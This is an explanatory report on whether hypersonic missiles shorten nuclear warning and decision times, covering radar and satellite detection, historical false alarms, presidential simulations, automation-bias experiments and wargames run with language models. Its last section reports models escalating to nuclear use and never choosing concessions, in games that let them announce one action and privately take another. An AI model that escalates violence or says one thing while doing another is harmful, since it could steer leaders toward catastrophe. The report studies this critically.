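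The depressed-trajectory missile in the table carries a lighter payload than the glider, because a modern nuclear warhead can weigh 500 kg or less. With equal payloads the difference in flight time is smaller, but the ballistic missile still arrives sooner at every intercontinental range that Tracy and Wright modelled, and its lead grows with distance.

Depressed trajectories waste energy, so an attacker has to give up range or payload, or use a bigger rocket. One could therefore fairly compare gliders with missiles fired on the usual arc instead, and by that comparison a glider saves Russia about five minutes. But Russia could also save those minutes by firing an ordinary missile on a depressed trajectory, so an American planner who worries about a 25-minute attack should already have worried about a 21-minute one.

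Gliders with more lift for the same drag might do somewhat better, since they keep their speed longer. The HTV-2 had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 2.6. *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator* (Tracy, Wright and colleagues, 2026), the manual for a free online model, puts this near the practical upper limit. It treats values much above 3 as unrealistic, partly because a more slender glider would overheat.

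Hyten's 15 minutes would require a launch much closer to the United States. A ballistic missile launched from the same place would also arrive early, so the short time comes from the distance. Tracy and Wright argue that Pentagon officials used comparisons like this one to build support for new weapons. Their evidence on flight times is stronger than their evidence on motives, and Hyten did mention the launch point in his answer.

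Gliders have a clearer advantage against missile defences. The main American long-range interceptors cannot hit anything below about 100 km, and a glider spends most of its flight below that. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, which studied the non-nuclear missiles the American services are developing, found that ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads could do much the same job. It estimated that buying 300 hypersonic missiles and keeping them for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion, against $13.4 billion for the ballistic ones. Hypersonic missiles would be harder to stop only if the enemy had very effective long-range defences, which no potential US adversary had deployed.

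Russia and China face American defences, so gliders make more sense for them. A Russian glider that can get past the interceptors after an American first strike adds to Russia's second-strike capability, so it might leave Russian leaders under less pressure to fire early.

### How far a radar can see

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. For a radar at sea level on a smooth Earth, the greatest distance at which it can see an object is

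d = √(2Rh + h²)

where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and h is the object's height. A glider late in its flight, 37 km up, comes into view at about 690 km. If it is moving at 3.5 km/s, it covers that distance in a little over three minutes. A ballistic warhead 1,000 km up comes into view at about 3,700 km, more than five times as far away.

RAND's six-minute estimate fits this calculation if RAND assumed a slower glider. Covering 690 km in six minutes requires an average speed of about 1.9 km/s, just above Mach 6, which is plausible for a shorter-range weapon near its target.

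For the American president, late radar detection could matter more than the shorter flight time. If a glider took 25 minutes to arrive, the president would have to decide by minute 15 to be able to fire the silo missiles before it hit. A radar near the target would first detect the glider at about minute 22. The radar check, which comes between minutes 10 and 15 in an ordinary attack, might therefore come too late for the president's decision.

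The three minutes apply only to a radar beside the target, but the American warning radars are far forward of the targets. In a scenario that Tracy and colleagues worked out, a Russian missile heading for North Dakota passes over Greenland while still above the atmosphere and starts to glide only when it reaches north-eastern Canada. The American radar in Greenland should have a good chance of detecting it before the glide begins. An attacker could make the glider dive earlier or take another route, but it would lose speed to drag during the longer time in the air, and to any turns.

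### What satellites can see

No one disputes that satellites can detect the launch of a long-range glider. These gliders use the same large rockets as intercontinental ballistic missiles, so the exhaust plume is just as bright. The United States would therefore learn of a glider attack about as early as any other, around minute one on Blair's timeline. The dispute is over whether satellites can track the glider after the rocket burns out.

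Pentagon officials have said that existing satellites would struggle to track hypersonic missiles. In 2020 the under secretary for research and engineering said hypersonic targets were at least 20 times dimmer than those the United States could track, and the head of the Missile Defense Agency had already asked the Senate for a new satellite network. Tracy and Wright answered that the officials were comparing the glider with a rocket plume, when they should have compared it with the faintest object the sensors can detect. Friction with the air heats the glider's surface to well over 1,000°C, so it glows in the infrared. They calculated that the oldest American warning satellites, the Defense Support Program (DSP), could detect a glider starting at 6 km/s for its first 19 minutes of gliding, and that the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) could detect it for nearly the whole glide.

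Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, found that the glider would be much dimmer than Tracy and Wright had estimated. The two aerospace engineers simulated the airflow around the same shape in detail, where Tracy and Wright had used a simpler heating formula. They identified two main errors in the earlier work. First, to get the lift that Tracy and Wright assumed, the glider has to fly with its nose tilted up by about 14 degrees, which shelters the upper surface that satellites see. Second, the heating formula overestimated temperatures under these conditions. Its version for turbulent air was based on just two cases from the Space Shuttle. When they also corrected the glider's drag, it flew higher, in thinner air, and was dimmer still.

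| Brightness at 6 km/s, in kilowatts per steradian | In the band DSP uses | In the band SBIRS uses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated minimum the satellite can detect | 20 | 6 |
| Tracy and Wright's glider | 43 | about 370 |
| Candler and Leyva's glider | 2.95 | 22.1 |

On these figures, the older DSP satellites would lose sight of the glider, so the 19 minutes of DSP visibility looks doubtful. The newer SBIRS satellites would still detect it, but with a much smaller margin.

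In their reply, *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, Tracy and Wright (2023) accepted the new data on the glider's angle and drag as an improvement. They pointed out that the corrected drag figure has little effect on flight time, because the glider settles at a height where the force on it is about the same. Candler and Leyva had not challenged the flight times. Tracy and Wright also raised a discrepancy that nobody has explained. An earlier simulation by a Chinese group, using similar methods on the same shape, found a brightness of about 100 kilowatts per steradian in conditions where Candler and Leyva found about 18. The two groups assumed different heights, but this does not seem to account for the whole gap.

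Both sides rely on public estimates of what the satellites can detect. The SBIRS figure comes from a 2004 study of a hypothetical system like it. Detection is least certain at the end of the flight, when the glider has slowed towards Mach 5 and cooled. In their first paper, Tracy and Wright calculated that after SBIRS lost track of it, a glider could turn up to 200 km to the side and fly 400 km further, so it might land anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania. If Candler and Leyva are right, SBIRS would lose the glider earlier, while it was flying faster, and the area would be larger.

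Even good satellite tracking would not fully replace radar, because a second infrared observation is not the independent check that American procedure calls for. Tracking could still help identify a false alarm like the one in 1983, because a glitch that looks like a launch is unlikely to be followed by what looks like a hot object moving steadily across Canada for 10 minutes.

### An unknown target and an unknown warhead

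Once a ballistic missile's engines burn out, its target is largely predictable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the United States should be able to detect a glider's launch but not predict its path. Staff must then either spend longer assessing the attack, which leaves the president less time to decide even though the missile lands no sooner, or brief the president without knowing what is under attack.

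Tracy and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about where a weapon like Russia's Avangard, an intercontinental glider, could land. In their scenario, the missile leaves a base south-west of Moscow and heads for the missile silos at Minot, North Dakota, 8,000 km away. It starts to glide about 3,000 km short of Minot at 6 km/s, fast enough to glide about 7,000 km. They simulated one straight flight and 18 with increasingly sharp turns to either side. The area these flights could reach included almost the whole continental United States.

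At that moment the glider is about nine minutes from Minot. (The manual gives nine minutes for the full 7,000 km, but that would require a speed of 13 km/s, which no glider reaches.) The president would have had to launch the silo missiles at least 10 minutes before impact. By that deadline, American officers could not have told from the glider's path whether it was going to hit silos, Washington or an ordinary airfield. The area it can reach shrinks as it flies, but most of the shrinking happens too late for this decision.

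How much this matters depends on the number of missiles. Satellites would still show how many were launched, and a few gliders cannot destroy hundreds of silos. A president who saw three gliders coming would have little reason to rush to fire the silo missiles, but good reason to leave Washington in case it was the target. If hundreds of ordinary missiles were also in the air, the main threat to the silos would be clear even if no one knew where the gliders were headed.

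Shorter-range gliders leave less doubt about their targets. The simulator's second case is a Chinese DF-17 missile fired from Ganzhou, in the south-east, at a ship in the middle of the South China Sea. It starts to glide at roughly 2.6 km/s and could reach much of that sea, but probably not Taiwan or the Philippines. China would have to launch in a different direction to hit either, and the other side could see that.

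The warhead is harder to identify, because no radar or satellite can see what a missile carries. Tracy and colleagues say Avangard can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The American gliders in development are all conventional. According to Wright and Tracy, in *Hypersonic Weapons*, interest grew after the attacks of September 2001, when officials wanted to hit terrorist groups anywhere in the world at short notice. American long-range ballistic missiles carry only nuclear warheads, so another country might have mistaken the launch of one for the start of a nuclear war. The United States first wanted long-range gliders partly to avoid this confusion, since a glider would look different from a ballistic missile.

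The HTV-2 would have looked different only once it began to glide. It flew on a rocket converted from a nuclear missile, and for the first 10 minutes a satellite would have detected a launch much like any other. By then, on Blair's timeline, an American president would already be in the briefing. The programme's test flights went badly, and the United States turned to slower gliders with ranges of a few thousand kilometres.

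### Regional distances

Nuclear-armed neighbours have far less time than the United States and Russia, and they had little before hypersonic missiles existed. A simple formula gives the flight time of a ballistic missile over a short distance, if one ignores the air, the time its engine burns and the curve of the Earth:

t = √(2d/g)

where d is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Real flights take a little longer. The table compares this with a hypersonic missile that averages Mach 7, or about 2.1 km/s. That is within the range the US Air Force planned for one of its gliders. The last column assumes a radar near the target and a missile 30 km up.

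| Route | Ballistic missile: flight time | Hypersonic missile: flight time | Hypersonic missile: radar warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamabad to New Delhi (690 km) | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Ganzhou to Taipei (670 km) | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Kaliningrad to London (1,400 km) | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Berlin to Moscow (1,600 km) | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |

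Between India and Pakistan, a hypersonic missile would arrive about a minute sooner than a ballistic missile. Flying low would cut the warning time by only a few more seconds unless hills blocked the radar's view, because nearly the whole route lies within the radar's horizon. Six minutes is already less than the American system takes to get a warning to the president, so neither country could run anything like the American process even against a ballistic missile. Hypersonic missiles therefore make a bad situation only slightly worse.

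On longer routes, a ballistic missile arrives before a hypersonic one, but ground radar detects the hypersonic missile much later. A ballistic missile on an ordinary trajectory reaches a height of about a quarter of the distance it travels, so a radar at the target could track it for most of its flight. A government that relied on ground radar would have five minutes' warning of a hypersonic missile instead of seven or eight. At 3,000 km, on RAND's figures, the warning would fall from 12 minutes to six. RAND's claim holds best for missiles fired at a state without warning satellites from one to a few thousand kilometres away.

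The United States and Russia have had such satellites since the 1970s, and China now has some. Other states could ask an ally for data or put radars further forward. RAND's researchers worried mostly about countries that could do neither. They reported that Europe, Japan, Australia and India were exploring hypersonic technology, and feared that states facing hypersonic missiles would put their own forces on a hair trigger.

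In Europe, the effect of hypersonic missiles on nuclear decisions depends on which country is the target. A shorter warning would endanger Britain's leaders but would not force them to launch, because all British warheads are for submarine-launched missiles. Russia, however, keeps silo missiles ready to launch and worries about an attack on Moscow. The US Army's new conventional glider has a reported range of more than 2,775 km, enough to reach Moscow from Germany. A ballistic missile from the same place would arrive sooner, but the 1987 INF Treaty banned American land-based missiles of that kind until it lapsed. The end of that ban shortened Moscow's warning time more than the invention of gliders did.

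Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so the danger there is that the United States or China misreads a conventional attack. Long before the DF-17 entered service, missiles launched from the Chinese mainland could reach Taiwan within minutes. A strike on Taiwan would not put the American president under the seven-minute deadline, because it would not threaten American silos or command.

### Missiles from submarines

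In the 1981 study for Congress, submarine-launched ballistic missiles reached Washington in 10 minutes, less than the about 15 minutes Hyten suggested for a hypersonic weapon.

Hypersonic cruise missiles may be an exception, because the work on intercontinental gliders does not cover them. Russia's ship-launched Zircon reportedly flies at Mach 6 to 8 and has a range of up to 1,000 km. It would take seven to nine minutes to fly that far. By the formula above, a ballistic missile would take about seven and a half minutes, plus the time its engine burns. The cruise missile would be harder to spot on radar, and its rocket is much smaller than an intercontinental glider's, so satellites might have more trouble detecting its launch. But ships that close to the coast would be easier to watch than submarines, especially in a crisis.

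The United States has faced submarine missiles with a 10-minute flight time since at least 1981, so a flight that short is not a new reason to automate its response. It relied on its own submarines instead. Unlike submarine missiles, hypersonic missiles leave the target in doubt until the last few minutes. Faster software would not remove that doubt, because until a glider turns, a computer has no more evidence of where it is going than an officer does.

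## Do people keep control when they have only minutes?

People have held fire in every known false alarm of a nuclear attack, usually because a second kind of sensor showed nothing. But almost all of these alarms ended before a leader had to decide anything. When researchers put volunteers in a president's position, most chose to launch. Other experiments show that people sometimes follow wrong advice from an AI, though people training to be officers do so less often.

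### Four false alarms

| Alarm | What failed | Time involved | Who caught it | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack appeared on the live warning system | About 6 minutes until leaders ruled out retaliation | Officers at NORAD and other command centres | Satellites showed no missiles |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages | 3 minutes to the first all-clear, 32 to the end of the last conference | NORAD staff | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
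| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight for missile launches | A few minutes to judge the alarm, before radar could check it | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer | None at first; radars later found nothing |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Norway's notice of a research rocket did not reach the radar crews | 10 to 15 minutes, if it had been a submarine missile aimed at Moscow | Russian warning officers | The rocket was heading away from Russia |

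In 1979, NORAD's computers showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellites had not confirmed any missiles.

The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* points to routine testing of an overloaded computer. UPI (2019) reported that NORAD's commander later said nobody could reproduce the exact failure. As designed, the system automatically passed the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memorandum to President Carter published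 by the National Security Archive.

Podvig has reconstructed the 1980 alarm from declassified documents on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the line was working. A chip costing 47 cents began inserting the digit 2 at random. On 3 June, in the early morning, this happened:

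- **02:25.** A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, shows two submarine missiles. Eighteen seconds later it shows 200.
- **02:27.** The duty controller orders bomber crews to their planes to start the engines.
- **02:28.** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. The crews soon shut the engines down.
- **02:31.** The display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
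- **02:39.** The Pentagon's duty officer, whose own display now shows 200 missiles, calls a conference. A minute later NORAD rates the information as false.
- **02:49.** The duty officer moves to a higher-level conference, although by then every command centre is convinced that the data are wrong.
- **02:51.** The Pacific commander's airborne command post takes off.
- **02:57.** The conference ends.

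Closing the incident took 32 minutes, longer than the whole missile flight on Blair's timeline. The officers had direct data from satellites and radars showing no attack, but still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig blames their checklists, which told them what to do about a missile count but not about a display that made no sense. The fault came back three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

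Defense Secretary Harold Brown took a calmer view. In a memo described by Time, he told Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading signals, but that there was no chance of anyone taking an irreversible step because of them. In June 1980, officers took only steps they could reverse, but kept taking them after they had good reason to stop, which fits both accounts.

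Petrov had less evidence to work with. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused new Soviet satellites to signal one American missile launch and then four more. He reported a false alarm before any radar could have checked the warning. Borger (2021), in *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, writes that Petrov went against protocol on a gut feeling. Podvig credits him with concluding that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but adds that the full story is a bit more complicated. Petrov made the right call, but he was probably not the last safeguard. If he had passed the warning up as genuine, his superiors could still have waited for the radars, which would have shown no missiles about 14 minutes before the supposed impact.

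In 1995 Russia's sensors worked properly, but a research rocket looked to radar crews like a missile from a submarine. Scientists had launched it from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was heading out to sea. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, although some specialists doubt the alarm was as serious as that suggests.

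### The limits of the record

Writers disagree about how close these alarms came to war. Borger says the world was within minutes of nuclear war in 1979, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's assurance a year later. Even basic facts are in doubt. In the best-known story about 1979, an aide's call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes that Brzezinski's military assistant made at the time raise doubts about whether the aide's call happened, and Brzezinski may have mixed up two alarms.

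Four cases is also a very small sample. If officers had an even chance of getting each serious alarm wrong, they would still get all four right one time in 16. The sample is biased too, because if one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study them.

There is much more evidence about routine warnings. American command centres held more than 3,000 low-level conferences in 1979 and 1980, and a real physical signal set off every one, according to a Senate report that Podvig cites. Staff judged fewer than 100 events a year to be a possible threat to North America. They were therefore well practised at sorting real launches, but much less practised at dealing with faults in their own computers. The computers sent false information two or three times a year, and nobody recorded these faults before June 1980.

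We can also learn almost nothing about presidents from the American alarms, because the top-level conference, which brings the president in, had never met by 1980. Yeltsin's case is the only one of the four in which a leader is known to have taken part, and its details are disputed. Researchers have had to use simulations to study how a leader might behave with only minutes left.

### Playing the president

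Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes. The participant sits at the president's desk in a virtual Oval Office until a siren sounds and an officer leads the way to a lift down to an underground situation room. In the scenario, sensors have detected with high confidence 299 Russian missiles, which are probably heading for American missile silos. About two million Americans are expected to die.

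A clock on the table counts down from 15 minutes, about twice as long as Blair's estimate of the president's decision time. When Borger tried the simulation as a reporter, a general warned that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if the clock ran out. An aide then laid out three options:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | Missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
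| Full strike on nuclear forces | A wider set of military targets | 10 to 25 million |
| Largest strike | Also war industries and the Russian leadership | 30 to 45 million |

Borger asked whether the warning could be a cyberattack, and the aides said they could not be sure. He rejected all three options and ordered an attack only if missiles landed, which would confirm that the warning was real. But Kütt told him that most participants picked an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond. Weiner thought that some chose an option just to make the experience end.

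Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supports the project. According to a Princeton seminar notice, the work consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations, and the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally under attack.

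Accounts differ on the share of participants who launched. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a 2026 podcast interview with Weiner, Riles puts it at two-thirds. The New European's *The brain and the bomb* describes an earlier session at the 2020 Munich Security Conference, where more than 100 officials and experts tried the simulation. It reports that the vast majority launched, many within five minutes. That account is second-hand, and the two sessions may have differed. Two-thirds seems the safer figure because it comes from a discussion with one of the researchers.

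A volunteer in a headset knows that nobody will die, which could make launching easier. A real president would also know much more about the crisis before the alarm. The general's warning and the three options also push participants towards launching, but a real briefing might do the same. The experiment is better evidence that people tend to accept the choices they are given than of how often a president would launch.

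Weiner tested this in a separate survey, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some respondents saw only a list of nuclear strikes, while others saw the same list with "don't launch" added. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, and some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They could refuse either way, but when the option wasn't listed they apparently did not think of it or did not feel able to.

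A list of options can also push people towards nuclear use. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, built on an older scenario in which a nuclear strike on Iran would save 20,000 American troops. Some respondents chose between no strike and a single strike. Others could choose no strike, a strike killing 100,000 civilians or one killing two million. With the larger strike on the list, more people chose the smaller one, including the kind of people who had refused when there were only two choices. Marketers call this the decoy effect, in which adding a bad option makes another look reasonable.

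These surveys tested members of the public, who faced no alarm or time pressure, so the effect on a president could be larger or smaller. Still, the results suggest that software choosing the president's options could sway the decision just by leaving out the option to wait.

### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults from nine countries for both errors.

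Each person looked at 10 pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or 10 seconds per picture and could use the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail as clues. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

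Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it too much before longer training improves their judgment. But only 25 of the 9,000 people in the study answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly, so the most knowledgeable group was small.

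In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
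| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a warning officer, because it counts only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences between the groups. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, but they still followed it about one time in 12, even though the pictures showed all the information they needed.

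Kahn and colleagues also conclude from the last row that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. They say they counted rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer, and they report 516 such rounds for cadets in the easier rounds. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of rounds, would have only about 519 rounds with any AI advice. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. The finding about bad advice does not have this problem, because a person who switched to a wrong answer did follow the AI.

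Cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be in real life, if the test record was accurate, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right.

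The cadets' task did not closely resemble a nuclear alarm. They had seconds instead of minutes, faced no danger, and could not ask a colleague or check another sensor. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Its results therefore do not cover an officer who never learns of a missile because software discarded the signal.

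Specialists worry about this problem, though there is little direct evidence on it. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey from the Institute for Security and Technology, 62% of 42 experts on nuclear and similar weapons put automation bias under time pressure among their top three risks from AI in nuclear weapon systems. The survey measures expert opinion, not how often automation bias occurs.

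### Sensors, training and permission to disbelieve

The historical record best supports independent sensors. In 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars that the faults had not affected showed no attack, and nobody needed unusual courage to believe them. Petrov did not have that evidence when he made his report. No experiment has measured how much a second sensor reduces mistakes, and good evidence does not always end an alarm quickly, as the 32-minute alarm in June 1980 showed. Officers also need a procedure that lets them act on the evidence.

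Podvig suggests that the 1980 checklists might have worked better with an option for an officer who did not trust the display and could not explain its behaviour. He doubts that any checklist can cover every case, but he is also wary of relying on "sound judgement", because officers trained to expect an attack at any minute will judge a strange signal with that expectation in mind. The assumptions behind the system may therefore matter more than whether a human is part of it.

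The president could have the same freedom. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. Weiner's survey supports including "do not launch". The change would cost almost nothing and take no time from the decision, though nobody knows how large the effect would be on a real president. Pausing to verify is useful only if the country can safely wait.

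Training probably helps, but the cadets' results are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Cadets are a selected group, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the comparison group had done the task three years earlier. The cadets also knew more about AI, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed bad advice once the researchers accounted for other differences. The cadets may have been more careful because of military training, selection or motivation. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI.

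Presidents get almost none. Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any except Carter had taken part in a realistic launch drill, Borger reported.

### Could AI have caught the false alarms?

People make mistakes too, sometimes by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. People may also have caused the 1979 alarm, if the story of the training tape is right, and failed to pass on Norway's notice in 1995.

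Agahi argues that AI would be especially useful for spotting faulty sensors, because technical failures have caused several false alarms. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is looking for AI that can combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find links that analysts miss.

It is unclear whether AI would have helped much in the four cases. In 1980 a simple rule that compared the number on the display with the sensor data would have exposed the fault, and NORAD fixed the problem by changing the format of its messages. In 1983 a model might have recognised the glare from the clouds, but only if its training data had included similar glare, and such data may have been scarce because the satellites were new. In 1995 software could have matched the rocket to the notice about it if anyone had entered the notice, which was missing because it was in someone's files.

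A good filter could also make its users less careful. Research reviewed in 2016 by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, and cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. For nuclear warnings, the trade-off looks like this:

false alarms believed = false alarms that reach staff × share that staff believe

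Suppose that staff see 10 serious false alarms in a decade and would believe one in 100 of them. An AI filter removes nine of the 10, but staff trust it enough to believe one in 10 of the alarms that get through. On average, they would believe as many false alarms as before. The filter reduces the risk only if it cuts the number of false alarms by a larger factor than it raises the chance that staff believe each remaining one. These numbers are invented, and no public study has measured both effects together in a warning centre.

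AI might be safer if it were used to look for signs that a warning is false, while people and ordinary software handled the alarm as they do now. But it could cast doubt on a warning of a real attack, which would matter most to a state that could not safely wait.

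## What AI models do in simulated nuclear crises

Weiner's survey suggests that people who see only a list of strikes are less likely to hold back. If staff used a language model to draft that list, or to forecast an enemy's next move as Peters proposes, the model's leanings could shape what the leader sees without anyone noticing. Researchers have tried to measure these leanings by having models manage simulated nuclear crises. Models escalate readily in some tests and rarely in others, and the test's design seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

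The best-known early tests date from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, run fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China wargame. According to Payne (2026) in *AI Arms and Influence*, the two groups agreed on much, but the models were more aggressive.

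### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a study in February 2026. He set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. In each game, the two players led invented powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and better technology, and the other had the larger army.

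A turn worked like this:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, its opponent and its own judgment.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces what it intends to do, then privately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. The simulation reveals both actions at once. The side that acted more forcefully gains territory.
5. If a side acted at the nuclear level, there is a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which raises its action by one to three steps. Only that side learns that it was an accident.

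The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, presented as descriptions without numbers. Eight were concessions, one was a return to pre-crisis positions, and 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other 10 were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. A side won by gaining five points of territory, or by being ahead when time ran out.

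### What the 95% figure counts

Many news reports said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The paper contains two 95% figures, each representing 20 of the 21 games. The first is for games in which both sides at least signalled a nuclear threat. The second is for games in which at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical use, meaning nuclear strikes on the battlefield. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first figure in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne.

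The rates for each model are lower, because a game counts towards the 95% if either side crosses the line:

| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Even the tactical figures probably overstate how often a nuclear weapon was used. Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no nuclear strike followed in those games, the true figure could be as low as 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

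Each game also gives both sides many chances to reach the tactical nuclear level. The models made about 650 choices in all, and an appendix to the paper lists only 28 at that level or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had ended every game with such a choice, choices at that level or above would make up no more than 11% of the total.

Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident in the simulation escalated it. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals for GPT-5.2 include these accidents without saying so. The simulation imposed accidents at random, and they happened in 86% of games, but some reporting attributed them to the models. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*,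 described them as the models exceeding their own reasoning.

The corrected figures are still high, and the models never chose any of the eight concessions. Using nuclear weapons also rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after four of the 28 choices in the appendix.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the models knew this from the start. Leaving out the games in which a model played itself, the wins were:

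| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed much more than Claude's when games had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. On Payne's scale, which runs from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for nuclear war, its average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198. Claude won less often with a deadline, largely because GPT-5.2 lost all three of their open-ended games but won all three with a deadline.

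Winning the game means holding more territory. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but the score does not count dead civilians, and a strike on the last turn has no aftermath because the game ends there. GPT-5.2's 75% win rate under a deadline therefore does not show that it gave better advice. Its 0% win rate came largely from refusing to escalate, which might have been the better advice for a real country.

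The win rates also come from very few games. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split as lopsided as Claude's or GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time, and a change as large as the one in GPT-5.2's nuclear use only about 0.3% of the time.

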